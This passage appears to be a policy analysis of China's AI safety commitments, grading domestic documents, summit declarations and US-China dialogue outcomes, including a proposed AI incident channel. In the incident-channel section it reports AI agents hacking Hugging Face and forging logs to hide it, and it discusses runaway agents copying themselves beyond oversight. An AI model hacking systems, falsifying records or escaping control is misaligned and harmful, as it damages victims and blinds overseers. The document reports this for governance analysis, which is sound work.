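Only the second is clearly a frontier risk, and Chen was unusually specific about it. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking had entered a stage of "AI against AI", in which some countries and organisations can find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. He worried about China's critical infrastructure. Because he presented the danger as coming from abroad, his examples give officials more reason to strengthen China's defences than to restrain Chinese developers.

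Two of the other risks are in effect arguments for developing AI faster. One is that foreigners will deny China advanced technology, which China can remedy by developing it at home. The other is warfare. Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, which a Chinese general could read as a reason to build more military AI.

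The list omits loss of control and help with biological weapons, which is surprising because the CAC had been talking about both. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, set out five kinds of AI safety risk at a press conference, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Nine days later Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran the headline that China's AI regulator "flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The two bodies' different jobs probably explain much of the difference. The ministry hunts spies, so it looks for hostile actors, and there may be none when an AI system escapes control.

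Chen's account of Xi's thinking also ranks the two goals. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Officials must meet a baseline but earn no credit for exceeding it.

### Has the wording become more concrete?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (June 2025) that China had "begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI", and that economic growth remained the leadership's immediate priority. The table shows whether the domestic texts alone support the first claim.

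| Text | Instruction on safety | Risks named | Body given the task | Date | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | Study and prevent potential risks | None | None | None | 2 |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Establish a supervision and regulation system | None | None | 2029, for all reforms | 3 |
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | Include AI safety in emergency planning | AI safety in general | Left to specialised plans | None | 1 |
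| Study session, April 2025 | Build monitoring, warning and response systems | "Unprecedented", not specified | None | None | 3 |
| "AI+" opinion, August 2025 | Establish and improve the same systems | Opaque models, hallucinations, discrimination | NDRC, for the programme as a whole | None for safety | 3 |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | The same systems | Much as in April 2025 | None | 2030, end of plan | 3 |
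| Chen's article, September 2026 | Speed up a risk prevention and control system | Six, including AI-enabled hacking | None in the call | None | 3 |

The means of preventing risks became more concrete between 2018 and April 2025, as "prevent risks" developed into three systems whose existence can be checked. The wording hardly changed after that, though it appeared in increasingly authoritative documents: a readout, then a State Council opinion, then a five-year plan. Singer and colleagues are right about how China's experts and diplomacy treat catastrophic risks, but the highest-ranking domestic texts provide little support for their view. The main exception is Chen's passage on hacking, which came more than a year after they wrote.

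Party decisions and plans are short, and their drafters leave technical dangers to regulators and standards bodies. This could explain why the documents don't mention those dangers, without implying a lack of concern. But the same drafters did include other technical subjects, such as high-end chips and basic software.

Warnings about loss of control have reached domestic readers through the Party and state press. A Xinhua commentary quoted part of Xi's sentence on it two days after his Shanghai speech, and Gu Yekai repeated the idea in the *People's Daily* in September. Gu used Xi's comparison of AI to a fast horse and warned that without reins it could become a wild one. He also wrote that AI has no consciousness of its own, so whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it and for what. That view is consistent with CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*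 (2026), which reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Gu's argument leaves out what most worries safety researchers, a system that does harm its users never intended.

On 1 December the *People's Daily* published a more practical article by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang named "system loss of control" as a risk and called for special monitoring of high-risk systems, auditable records, human backup and regular emergency drills. He has no power to order these measures, but he would have had less reason to ask for drills if the government were already holding them.

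## What Chinese leaders tell foreign audiences

Chinese officials have been more explicit with foreigners about AI escaping human control than the Party has been in its main domestic documents. But they have mostly addressed their proposals to the whole world. China also did not join the one summit text in which governments planned to define when an AI model becomes too dangerous.

### The stop button

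The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the effects of AI might exceed the limits of human understanding and compared the technology to a wild horse that could run away. He wanted the international community to set up systems to warn of risks and respond to them, test AI throughout its life cycle, and make sure people could press a "stop button" at critical moments.

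The phrase "stop button" comes from the Chinese mission's English text, published as Zhang (2023), *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. The UN Security Council's English record has "pause button". Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the Chinese record has 摁下停止键, "press the stop button", so the mission's version is closer. He didn't explain whether the button would stop one misbehaving system, a company's training of a new model, or AI development in general. The first is the most natural reading, because he mentioned the button in the same sentence as testing.

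Zhang named measures, which puts his remarks at level 3 on the commitment scale. The remarks are a proposal, though, because he asked "the international community" to act. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing risky technologies that could have serious consequences. Chinese officials seldom call for restraint at the development stage, but this request required little of Chinese companies because most of the leading companies in mid-2023 were American.

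He used the same term for risk warning, 风险预警, that Xi used at the Politburo study session 21 months later. Diplomats may have tried out the message abroad before the leadership gave it to officials at home, or both men may have taken the term from emergency planning.

Other speakers at the debate took clearer positions. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted governments to negotiate a treaty to monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it threatened human existence. Russia's representative doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI and opposed any supranational body to oversee it. Zhang's position was closer to Mozambique's, since he supported a coordinating role for the UN, but he did not propose a treaty.

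Zhang's speech is popular with people who hope for an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI, included it in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In MIRI's shortened version of one sentence, Zhang appears to call it "necessary [...] to regulate the development of AI". In the full sentence, he wanted two ethical principles, "people-oriented" and "AI for good", to guide how AI develops. He did mention laws in the next sentence, but he wanted each country to write its own.

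### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the secretary-general for circulation, with a covering letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

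The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes its safety proposals in one paragraph. It says that countries should promote "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", and that the organisations that develop AI should ensure that it "always remains under human control". These are again level 3 proposals, introduced with "we would like to suggest". The text does not define the risk levels, so a developer could not work out from it which models need testing or what result would count as a failure.

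China said on its own behalf that it supported discussions at the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. This commitment is easy to keep, because a government can support discussions for years without accepting an institution. The drafters also wanted decisions by consensus and a "gradual approach", which would let a few unwilling governments delay a rule on testing.

Elsewhere in the text, China objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before Xi's announcement. Chinese diplomats often accuse the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security. That phrase appears in neither the Initiative nor Zhang's speech, but the complaint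 is the same, and Zhang had spoken of countries that use "pretexts" to obstruct others.

### Which summit texts China signed

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain two weeks after the Initiative. China's delegate, vice science minister Wu Zhaohui, repeated the Initiative's lines on risk-level testing and human control almost word for word, as quoted in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

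China, 27 other countries and the European Union then agreed to a much more pointed text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. "Catastrophic" was a stronger word than any used by Zhang or in the Initiative.

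The declaration is also the closest China has come to a commitment on frontier risk at a multilateral forum, because "we" means the governments that agreed to it. They resolved to deepen their cooperation on these risks and to support an international network of safety research. They also agreed to focus on building "risk-based policies" in their own countries, including tools for safety testing. I would put this at level 3. The text sets no deadlines, and phrases such as "as appropriate" and "national circumstances" let each government decide how much to do.

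The next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, went further. In its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU's representative named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving its users or copying itself. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit, in Paris. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models. Even this statement falls just short of level 4, because the ministers called their timetable an "ambition".

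China took part in the Seoul discussions in person but is not listed as a signatory, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China attended the ministerial meetings without joining the agreement. Ten countries signed a separate leaders' text, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but China did not.

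China's absence from the ministerial statement is weak evidence that Beijing will sign statements that warn of risks but not ones that call for thresholds. Neither the UK government nor MLex gave a reason for the absence, and Brazil, which had also joined at Bletchley, did not sign either. China may have objected to thresholds or to outside evaluations. It may also have disliked joining an agenda that the United States and its allies had largely set, or a text that gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes before China had one.

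The positions changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists China among the signatories of the summit's statement, while Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The subject had also changed, with the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) emphasising the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. China had promoted these aims for years, so it gave up little by signing. The launch of CnAISDA in Paris was more important for Chinese AI safety. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, China and the United States both endorsed a voluntary declaration.

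### Ding Xuexiang's brakes

Probably the best-known Chinese remark about AI risk came from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who was answering a question after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. The remark is not in the prepared speech, Ding (2025), *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism*, which treats AI as an economic opportunity and a source of growing inequality between rich and poor countries.

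According to the official summary published by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not feel safe pressing the accelerator if he doubts the brakes. He warned that disorderly competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding's comments were deliberate, since the government published the summary itself.

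Ding also said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". It is unusual for a member of the Politburo Standing Committee to promise restraint by China itself. But he didn't define "excessive", so China could double its spending on frontier models and still call its competition moderate. Because nobody could recognise a breach, the promise stays at level 2. He added that China had already put "robust regulatory systems" in place. On that view, China already has the safeguards it needs to develop AI faster.

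MIRI quotes a stronger version from a recording of the event, in which Ding warns against allowing "this reckless competition" to continue. That wording implies the race has already begun, while the official summary mentions it only as a possibility. In MIRI's version, Ding also says China is ready to help write "robust rules" at the UN, whereas the official summary says only that it is important to support the UN and write such rules. Both versions are translations, and an interpreter working live may have chosen the stronger words. The official summary is the safer guide to what Beijing was willing to officially endorse.

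Ding cited the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as models for AI governance. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Ding didn't mention inspection, but if he had the nuclear model in mind, he was suggesting something far more intrusive than any Chinese official has proposed for AI.

### Shanghai, July 2025

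Opening WAIC in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI and called for more agreement on how to balance development and safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Both are aims (level 2). Concordia AI, whose staff attended the speech, found little new compared with his speech the year before. Li went into more depth than the official summary suggests, but the government did not publish his full remarks.

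The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released the same day, is more detailed. The tenth of its 13 points, as translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency response, and ways to trace how people use AI services to prevent misuse. These are all measures, at level 3. The plan calls on "all parties" to carry them out. Concordia AI pointed out that it names no government body to do the work and was released under the conference's name instead of the central government's. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) summarises the plan in two paragraphs about openness and innovation and leaves out risk testing.

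The plan also backs a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The following month, the General Assembly set up both and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use the dialogue to compare their approaches, but it cannot impose rules.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Li had also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Within a year, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names eight of the other founders, none of which is home to a leading frontier AI developer: Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela,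 Ethiopia and Cameroon.

WAICO's purposes are to promote international cooperation and global governance, to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", and to benefit all humanity, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The word "safe" is the account's closest reference to frontier risk, and it doesn't mention loss of control, weapons, testing or thresholds. The account is only a few sentences long, so it may omit a relevant clause of the agreement. But the three goals that Chinese state media announced for the organisation in 2025 were no more specific: sharing the gains from AI, narrowing the gap between countries, and coordinating governance.

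WAICO shows that Beijing can turn a diplomatic proposal into an institution quickly when it wants to. For now, its purposes suggest a development organisation, but it could become useful for safety if, for instance, its members agreed on common tests or a system for reporting accidents. It is also hard to reconcile with China's insistence on UN leadership, because it is outside the UN system, although the secretary-general attended the signing.

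### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

China had its next chance to shape an international text as host of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States. In July 2026 APEC's digital and AI ministers adopted a statement in Chengdu that set out a framework for cooperation on AI development. On 17 November, the day before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat chairing the preparatory talks, told reporters that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI. They had discussed its "safe deployment and responsible application", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

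Stan (2026) noted in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* that Chen gave no details of what APEC members had agreed. His statement is level 2 at most, because every government shares the aim of "safe deployment". Agreeing on more would have been hard that week, because on 16 November the United States had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad.

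### Testing without thresholds

The grades in the table apply only to each text's safety content. WAICO, for example, is a firm achievement, though its safety purpose is vague.

| Statement | Who is to act | Most specific safety content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, July 2023 | International community | Warning systems, testing, a stop button | 3 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | All countries; developers | Testing by risk level | 3 |
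| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signatories, including China | Risk-based policies, research network | 3 |
| Ding, January 2025 | China; the UN | No "excessive" competition | 2 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signatories, including China | Safety as a general aim | 2 |
| Li, July 2025 | Everyone | Human control | 2 |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "All parties" | Testing, threat sharing, emergency response | 3 |
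| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 29 members | AI in a "safe" direction | 2 |
| Chen on APEC, November 2026 | APEC members | "Safe deployment" | 2 |

Chinese officials talk most often about helping developing countries, giving the UN a leading role, and opposing technological barriers. All three positions serve China's interests, because developing countries are a majority at the UN and fewer barriers would mean more chips for Chinese companies. The positions may still be sincere, and other countries hold them too. At the Security Council debate, Brazil's representative also wanted the UN to lead, and preferred the General Assembly because every country has a seat there.

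Zhang, Wu, the Initiative and the Action Plan all propose testing as well. But the Chinese proposals don't set a threshold, meaning a result so bad that the developer would have to stop or add safeguards. Without one, a company could test a model, find that it helps amateurs make a pathogen, and release it anyway without going against anything China has proposed abroad. The proposals also don't provide for outsiders to inspect a developer's work.

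The nearest thing to outside checking is the Action Plan's mention of "mutual recognition platforms for security assessment". To accept each other's test results, countries would have to agree on what to test and how, and have some reason to trust each other's testers. That would be a real step towards verification. But the Action Plan lists the platforms under helping developing countries, between joint laboratories and training courses, rather than under safety.

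## What China has agreed with the United States

An agreement with the United States differs from a speech because a rival government will be watching whether Beijing keeps it. Since 2024 the two countries have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, that their officials should talk about AI, and that they should have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They have not announced any rules that Chinese or American developers would have to follow.

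### Geneva and the nuclear statement

In November 2023 China and the United States recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). They issued no joint statement and started no joint project. According to the readouts compared in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both acknowledged that AI carries serious risks, which is level 1 on the commitment scale.

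The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry in supporting roles. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

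At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The statement is an aim (level 2), but it is less vague than most. A government that let an AI system decide on a launch would clearly have broken it. However, outsiders would be unlikely to find out, because nuclear command systems are secret and neither president offered to let the other side check. The statement also does not rule out AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response to a human who has a few minutes to decide.

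Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter AI Safety in China, he wants the two governments to agree on red lines and on detailed ways to assess the risks. He also wants to extend the understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

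### Why the talks stopped and resumed

China and the United States agreed to hold a second round of talks after Geneva, but it never took place. The Asia Society reports that the channel did not survive the change of US president, mainly because of how it was staffed. The State Department post of one of the two American leads also disappeared. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested.

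The freeze in the official dialogue is poor evidence that Beijing was unwilling to talk. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for the dialogue to resume. The change of US president can't explain the whole delay, though, since Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva talks.

The US government changed its mind because of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities also worried China's state security minister. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials said that alarm in both governments had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

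### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one. When asked about guardrails on Fox News, Trump said they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some.

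Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His statement was more specific than the Chinese announcement, which had promised a dialogue without naming its subject.

The subject Bessent described is narrower than the one many Chinese experts wanted. Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists requires developers to do little about the risk that their own models escape control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, had warned during the visit that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top"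 on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. These remarks suggest that Beijing would accept a wider agenda, but they don't show that it asked for one.

The agreement to start a dialogue is at level 3 because it names a measure but gives no date. Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timeline, and the talks began more than four months later.

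### Washington, September 2026

Laurie Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. It also intended to complain about distillation, the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Americans how important the talks were and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected a first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

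Reuters reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September. Chen's sources had expected talks only on AI. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

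Putting AI under the trade talks places it in a channel that already brings senior officials together, and a vice premier can get several ministries to cooperate far more easily than the head of a foreign ministry department can. But neither China's commerce ministry nor the US Treasury specialises in testing AI models, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could now halt the AI talks too.

Hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence (SI)", his new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump's claim had some basis, because earlier that month China had signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 text meant to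 discourage AI-specific regulation. But signing it is hard to reconcile with the NDRC's promise in July to speed up China's AI law.

Both governments published lists of results after the visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026), which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes and summarises.

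| | Chinese list | American fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next round | In November 2026 | By November |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Not mentioned | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" |

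The American and Chinese texts match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. In November the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix TV still put 超级智能 ("super intelligence") in quotation marks, in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

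Trump uses "SI" as a synonym for AI, so the channel probably has the same scope under either name. If "SI" kept its usual meaning of AI far more capable than humans, the two governments would disagree about when to use the channel. For example, a fraud ring using an ordinary chatbot could cause an AI incident but not an SI incident. The White House claims that Beijing agreed to adopt the new name, but Beijing does not seem to have done so, which is why one government's account should not be treated as the position of both.

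The promise of a November round is at level 4 because it has a date. The promise to open the channel is at level 3 because neither list gives a date for it. In both cases the promised action is only communication between governments.

Four days after the visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His position is compatible with an incident channel but not with joint rules for developers.

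### How an incident channel would have to work

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to forge logs to hide what they had done. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese investigators would see an attack by American software and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that China and the United States could each mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

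To prevent the mistake, OpenAI would first have to notice that its agents had escaped its control, and then tell the US government. An American office with authority to use the channel would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough and send a warning. The warning would have to identify the agents, say which systems they had reached, explain how to block them and state that nobody had ordered the attack. A Chinese office would have to be ready to receive it at any hour, pass it to the power company and the police, and reply. Meanwhile, someone in Beijing would have to persuade the army and the intelligence services to hold off any retaliation. If a Chinese model escaped, the two countries would swap roles.

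The two governments also need to agree on what triggers a warning. The trigger could be harm, such as damage to critical infrastructure, which is easy to recognise but may come too late. It could also be behaviour, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers without instructions. A third option is a dangerous test result before any harm occurs, which would give the most time but require each side to reveal what its newest models can do.

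Even with a clear trigger, each government would have reasons to stay silent. A warning about a software flaw could help the other side's hackers exploit it, and the developer would want to protect its reputation. The recipient would also have reason to doubt the warning, since a government could pass off a deliberate attack as a runaway agent. Technical records could settle the question, but they might also expose how the model works.

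Little of this has been publicly settled, as the table shows. The table draws on the two official lists, Bessent's statements, Berkowitz, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who sends and receives warnings? | The two governments, with no office named |
| Whose incidents does it cover? | Those involving the sender's own models, according to Bessent |
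| What triggers a warning? | A "serious" incident, not defined |
| Is a warning compulsory? | Neither government has said so |
| What must it contain? | Not stated |
| What must the recipient do? | Not stated |
| When does the channel open? | Not stated |

The Chinese wording doesn't narrow the scope. Caixin's summary of the agreement uses 人工智能相关事件, "AI-related incidents", and 事件 can mean an accident, an attack or an event. China also has no public domestic definition of an AI emergency, so an official in Beijing would have little guidance when deciding whether to alert Washington.

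The governments may have settled some of these questions in private, and they would have good reasons not to publish contact details or technical procedures. A secret procedure could work well in a crisis. But the governments could publish the kinds of incident that call for a warning without revealing those details, and outsiders can't tell whether either side has failed to send a warning unless they do.

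Even with a direct line, one side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel if one side mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack.

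### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda was much wider than the one he had described in May. On 12 November a *China Daily* editorial backed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

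Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said they "didn't get into the definition". Trump described a shared opinion rather than the agreement reported in the headline. The statement is at level 2 because the guardrails have no published content, and it rests on Trump's account.

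Reports differ on Trump's exact words. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, quotes him as saying that China has "limitless demand" for American farm goods, while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) has "insatiable appetite". BigGo converts the summit's dollar figures into yen, and its quotations were probably translated into another language and back into English, so they are a guide to what Trump meant rather than to his exact wording.

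That day, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it, which makes strict guardrails unlikely. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round, because by early December neither government appeared to have published a readout of one. Bessent was due to travel to Shenzhen, and He Lifeng, who had met him in New York, was his most likely counterpart. They may have discussed AI there and counted that as the November round. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a caption in Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

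The silence on AI is more noticeable because the two governments did report on trade. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first session by video on 13 November. Neither government has given the public a way to tell whether an AI round took place by the end of the month. If none did, they broke the only dated promise they had made to each other on AI.

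### A first step or a promise to talk

The table grades what the two sides agreed.

| Step | What they agreed | What is missing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI carries serious risks | Any joint text or action | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control nuclear use | Rules and checks | 2 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Start an AI dialogue | Date and agenda | 3 |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue | Meet again in November | Any action beyond talking | 4 |
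| Washington, September 2026: channel | Create a line for AI incidents | Trigger, office, response and date | 3 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" are desirable, according to Trump | A definition | 2 |

Supporters of the talks mostly defend them as a first step. After the May summit, AI Safety in China wrote that the new dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze and could lead to more substantive results. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results from the September talks but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects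 for cooperation "promising".

The main precedent in favour of further talks is the nuclear statement, which *AI Safety in China* credits to the Geneva talks. The timing is consistent with that, but Xi and Biden could have reached the same understanding through other channels. The lack of a second round after Geneva counts against further talks.

Sceptics can object that the talks, however useful, have not obliged anyone to do anything. A Chinese or American company that released a dangerous model would not breach anything in the September lists. The Chinese government has not publicly promised to report particular kinds of incident, so it could learn of a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory and not disclose it.

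The sceptics are right about what has been agreed so far, because the September promises set up a way to communicate but do not restrain either side's developers. The promises could still be valuable, since a warning could prevent a mistaken retaliation even if neither country ever regulated a model. Without restraints on developers, though, the talks are weak evidence that China is committed to controlling frontier AI. They are equally weak evidence that China refuses to make that commitment, because Trump had publicly ruled out strong regulation.

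Chinese experts have suggested what a stronger agreement would need. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries agreed on such requirements and applied them to their companies, these would be the first duties to come out of the talks. Xi and Trump are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

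## How to read official statements as signals

Xi's warnings about AI do not oblige any Chinese developer to act, but they may still be signals of what the leadership thinks. A signal is a statement or act from which outsiders can learn something that the sender knows and they don't. Here, outsiders want to know whether China's leaders are serious about frontier risk, meaning they would accept slower AI progress to reduce it. A statement is better evidence of this if leaders who were not serious would have been unlikely to make it.

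### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make or abandon without penalty, can still be informative. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the idea to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that two parties can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer. China and the United States would both suffer if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, so neither gains much by misleading the other about that danger, but each has good reason to mislead the other about chip controls. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think officials give some evidence of what they want when they keep stressing the same goals.

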